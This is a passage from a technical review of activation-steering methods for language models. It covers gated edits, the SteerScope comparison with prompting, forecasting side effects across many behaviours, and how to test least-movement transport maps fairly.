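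They also trained the gate and the LinEAS map together, adding a penalty on the squared distance that control sentences move. Without the penalty, the gates stayed close to 1 for every input. The penalty applies the least-movement principle to inputs that should not change. This requires no conjecture about counterparts, because each of these inputs should stay where it started. Joint training cut toxicity on Gemma to 0.9 per cent with an MMLU score of 51.6, but it removed no more toxicity from the Qwen models than the separately trained gate did.

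Ungated steering can disrupt a model's response to an unrelated prompt, as a test with bananas in place of toxicity shows. The source was sentences about bananas and the target was refusals. Given the opening of a fairy tale, the model went off topic under ungated CAA, ITI and LinEAS at strength 1, and under two of them it wrote about programming. With the gate and a strength of 2, it continued the tale under all three methods. On a prompt about a monkey that eats bananas, the model with gated LinEAS wrote about apples and oranges, which avoided bananas but was not the intended refusal.

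The gate is only as accurate as its classifier, and 32 control sentences cannot represent everything people ask a model. If a medical question resembles the toxic sentences more than the control ones, the gate will apply most of the edit to it.

### Twenty-three methods and a prompt

Toxicity, perplexity and MMLU cover little of what a model does. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) present a much broader test, SteerScope, in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*. They compared 23 methods on two Gemma-2 chat models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using 15 measures. Each method had to make the model bring a given concept into its answers, for up to 500 concepts. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept. Eleven of the measures track side effects, including changes in fluency, relevance to the question, mathematics, social bias, and refusals of harmful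 and harmless requests. Yang and colleagues express each loss as a share of the measure's range, then average the eleven losses.

The baseline was a short prompt for each concept, written by another model and placed before the question. No activation method expressed the concept more strongly than this prompt without also causing larger side effects. A-PSR, which learns a direction and adjusts its strength for each token, raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, but it lowered the eleven measures by an average of 11 and 12 per cent of their ranges. For most methods with adjustable strength, side effects grew along with the intended effect.

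The result depends little on how one weights the measures. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights and checked each time whether any rival beat the prompt on both effect and side effects. When every set of weights was equally likely, no rival did in at least 99.8 per cent of draws. When the weights fell mostly on a few measures, the figure was 89 per cent for the smaller model and 92 per cent for the larger.

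SteerScope tests the difference of means but not AcT, LinEAS, CHaRS or MiMiC. Of the methods it tests, the most similar to those four is FLAS, a neural network that moves activations in several small steps along a learned flow, which need not be the shortest route. The difference of means did badly. On the smaller model, it raised concept expression by only 0.31 points, compared with 0.96 for the prompt, and reduced fluency far more. Mismatched topics are unlikely to explain this, because the examples with and without the concept answered the same instructions.

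A least-movement map might not do much better, since neither AcT's linear map nor CHaRS clearly improved on a mean shift in the earlier toxicity tests. But SteerScope applies the difference of means at one layer, while AcT fits its maps layer by layer, so AcT would not necessarily score as poorly. SteerScope did not test whether any transport map can match a well-written prompt.

Yang and colleagues also tried prompts in languages absent from the training examples. The next table compares English with the average of Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish on the smaller model, in points on a scale from 0 to 2.

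| | gain in concept, English / other | loss of relevance, English / other | loss of fluency, English / other |
|---|---|---|---|
| prompt | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| difference of means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |
| FLAS | 1.06 / 0.47 | 0.67 / 0.57 | 0.15 / 0.28 |

The difference of means kept its full effect in other languages, but its side effects more than doubled. Relevance fell more than in English for 11 of the 13 methods compared, and fluency fell more for 9. Testing only for the intended behaviour would miss these added side effects. FLAS lost over half its effect, which may be a sign that flexible maps extrapolate poorly, but A-PSR is also a learned method and still worked well.

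### Forecasting which behaviours change

Ong and colleagues steered models using the difference of means. For each behaviour they steered, they measured which of 67 behaviours changed and in which direction. The side effects varied widely. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards initiative significantly changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the model's detection of harmful intent changed 9. The largest single effect came from steering towards clearer explanations of policy, which raised initiative by 1.09 points on a scale from 1 to 4.

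The side effects are also asymmetric. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18 to 26 per cent had effects with opposite signs. No measure of similarity between two steering vectors can predict this asymmetry, because the similarity is the same in both directions. The best such measure explained at most 23 per cent of the variation in side effects. Low similarity to the refusal direction did not indicate that a vector would leave refusals unchanged, though some developers check this similarity before using a vector.

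Their forecast instead treats the steered and the affected behaviour differently. It needs only 1,300 to 2,000 ordinary replies from the unsteered model, compared with about 128,000 steered replies for the full table. From these replies they fit two things:

- a probe $r_j$ for each behaviour, which estimates its score from the activation at a later layer;
- a matrix $W$, which predicts the later layer's activation from the one at the edited layer.

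If $v_i$ is the steering vector for behaviour $i$, the predicted change in behaviour $j$ is proportional to

$$(W v_i)\cdot r_j.$$

This allows the two effects to have opposite signs. For example, let $W$ be the identity. Suppose thoroughness has the steering vector (1, 0) and the probe (1, −1), and uncertainty disclosure has the steering vector (0, 1) and the probe (1, 1). Steering towards thoroughness changes disclosure by $(1,0)\cdot(1,1) = 1$, while steering towards disclosure changes thoroughness by $(0,1)\cdot(1,-1) = -1$. Because the steering vectors are perpendicular, someone checking only their similarity would predict no effect either way.

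Ong and colleagues tested the forecast on behaviours whose measured side effects they had held back. The table shows the average rank correlation between the forecast and measured effects, given as a range across the three models and two ways of holding behaviours back.

| | rank correlation |
|---|---|
| similarity of steering vectors | 0.14 to 0.28 |
| forecast | 0.27 to 0.39 |
| actual change in activations, read by the same probes | 0.27 to 0.45 |
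| limit set by measurement noise | 0.79 to 0.91 |

The forecast predicts the direction of side effects better than these correlations suggest. For the tenth of side effects that it predicted to be largest, it gave the right sign in 68 to 78 per cent of cases, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common sign. It was less accurate at identifying the largest effects than a forecast based only on which behaviours tend to respond to steering. The affected behaviour alone accounts for 34 to 49 per cent of the variance in the size of side effects, and the steered behaviour for only 5 to 15 per cent. A language model produced all the scores, and a human rater's ordering agreed with them closely enough to meet the researchers' standard on only 4 of 15 behaviours.

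The third row is the most relevant to the least-movement principle. For that row, Ong and colleagues ran the edit and recorded exactly how the activations moved, but their linear probes still recovered only a modest part of the pattern.

Averaged over the source inputs, the forecast side effects would be the same for a fixed vector, MiMiC and a full transport map. The formula is linear, so this average depends only on the inputs' average displacement, which is the difference of means for every map that reaches the target. The forecasts can differ on other inputs. In the opening example, the map moves target inputs by 1 on average, and the fixed vector moves them by 2.

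### How much breaks, and what

These results are compatible with the close correlation between collateral damage and accuracy that Nguyen and colleagues reported for COAST. That correlation may just reflect how strong the edits were. But most of Ong and colleagues' 67 behaviours can rise as well as fall, and a distance is the same for a move and its reverse, so it cannot show whether a model will become more cautious or less.

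Even accuracy sometimes depends on the direction of an edit. In SteerScope, some edits raised the smaller model's MMLU score at low strengths. When Yang and colleagues reversed those edits, moving the activations just as far in the opposite direction, the gain vanished or became a loss.

Distance may therefore predict roughly how much an edit breaks, but not what it breaks. A small distance or low perplexity also doesn't prove that behaviour stayed the same. Ong and colleagues found many side effects at edit strengths that raised perplexity by at most 20 per cent.

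### What a fair test would measure

A transport map needs testing on at least three kinds of input: those it should change, those that already show the target behaviour, and unrelated ones, including some in languages and formats that the fitting examples lack. For the first kind, the test can use rewritten sentences as known counterparts. For the other two, the edited model should produce the same output as the unedited model, so the test can compare their outputs one by one. An exam score alone would miss changes if as many answers became correct as became wrong.

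Experiments should compare the transport map with other methods, including a fixed vector and a good prompt. All the activation edits should use the same gate, or none should use one, because otherwise a benefit of the gate would look like a benefit of the map. The experimenter should also compare the methods over a range of strengths, matching them by their effect on the target behaviour, and record the direction of change in many other behaviours chosen beforehand.

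To isolate the effect of least movement, the test also needs edits that reach the same target but move activations further. Such edits are easy to make with MiMiC by whitening the source activations, rotating them about their mean, undoing the whitening and then applying MiMiC. The edited activations have the same mean and covariance at every angle of rotation, but individual points generally move further than under MiMiC alone. If side effects grow with the angle, extra movement does harm, at least when it is arbitrary. A harder test would compare MiMiC with an edit that moves points further for a good reason, such as avoiding directions to which the model's output is sensitive.
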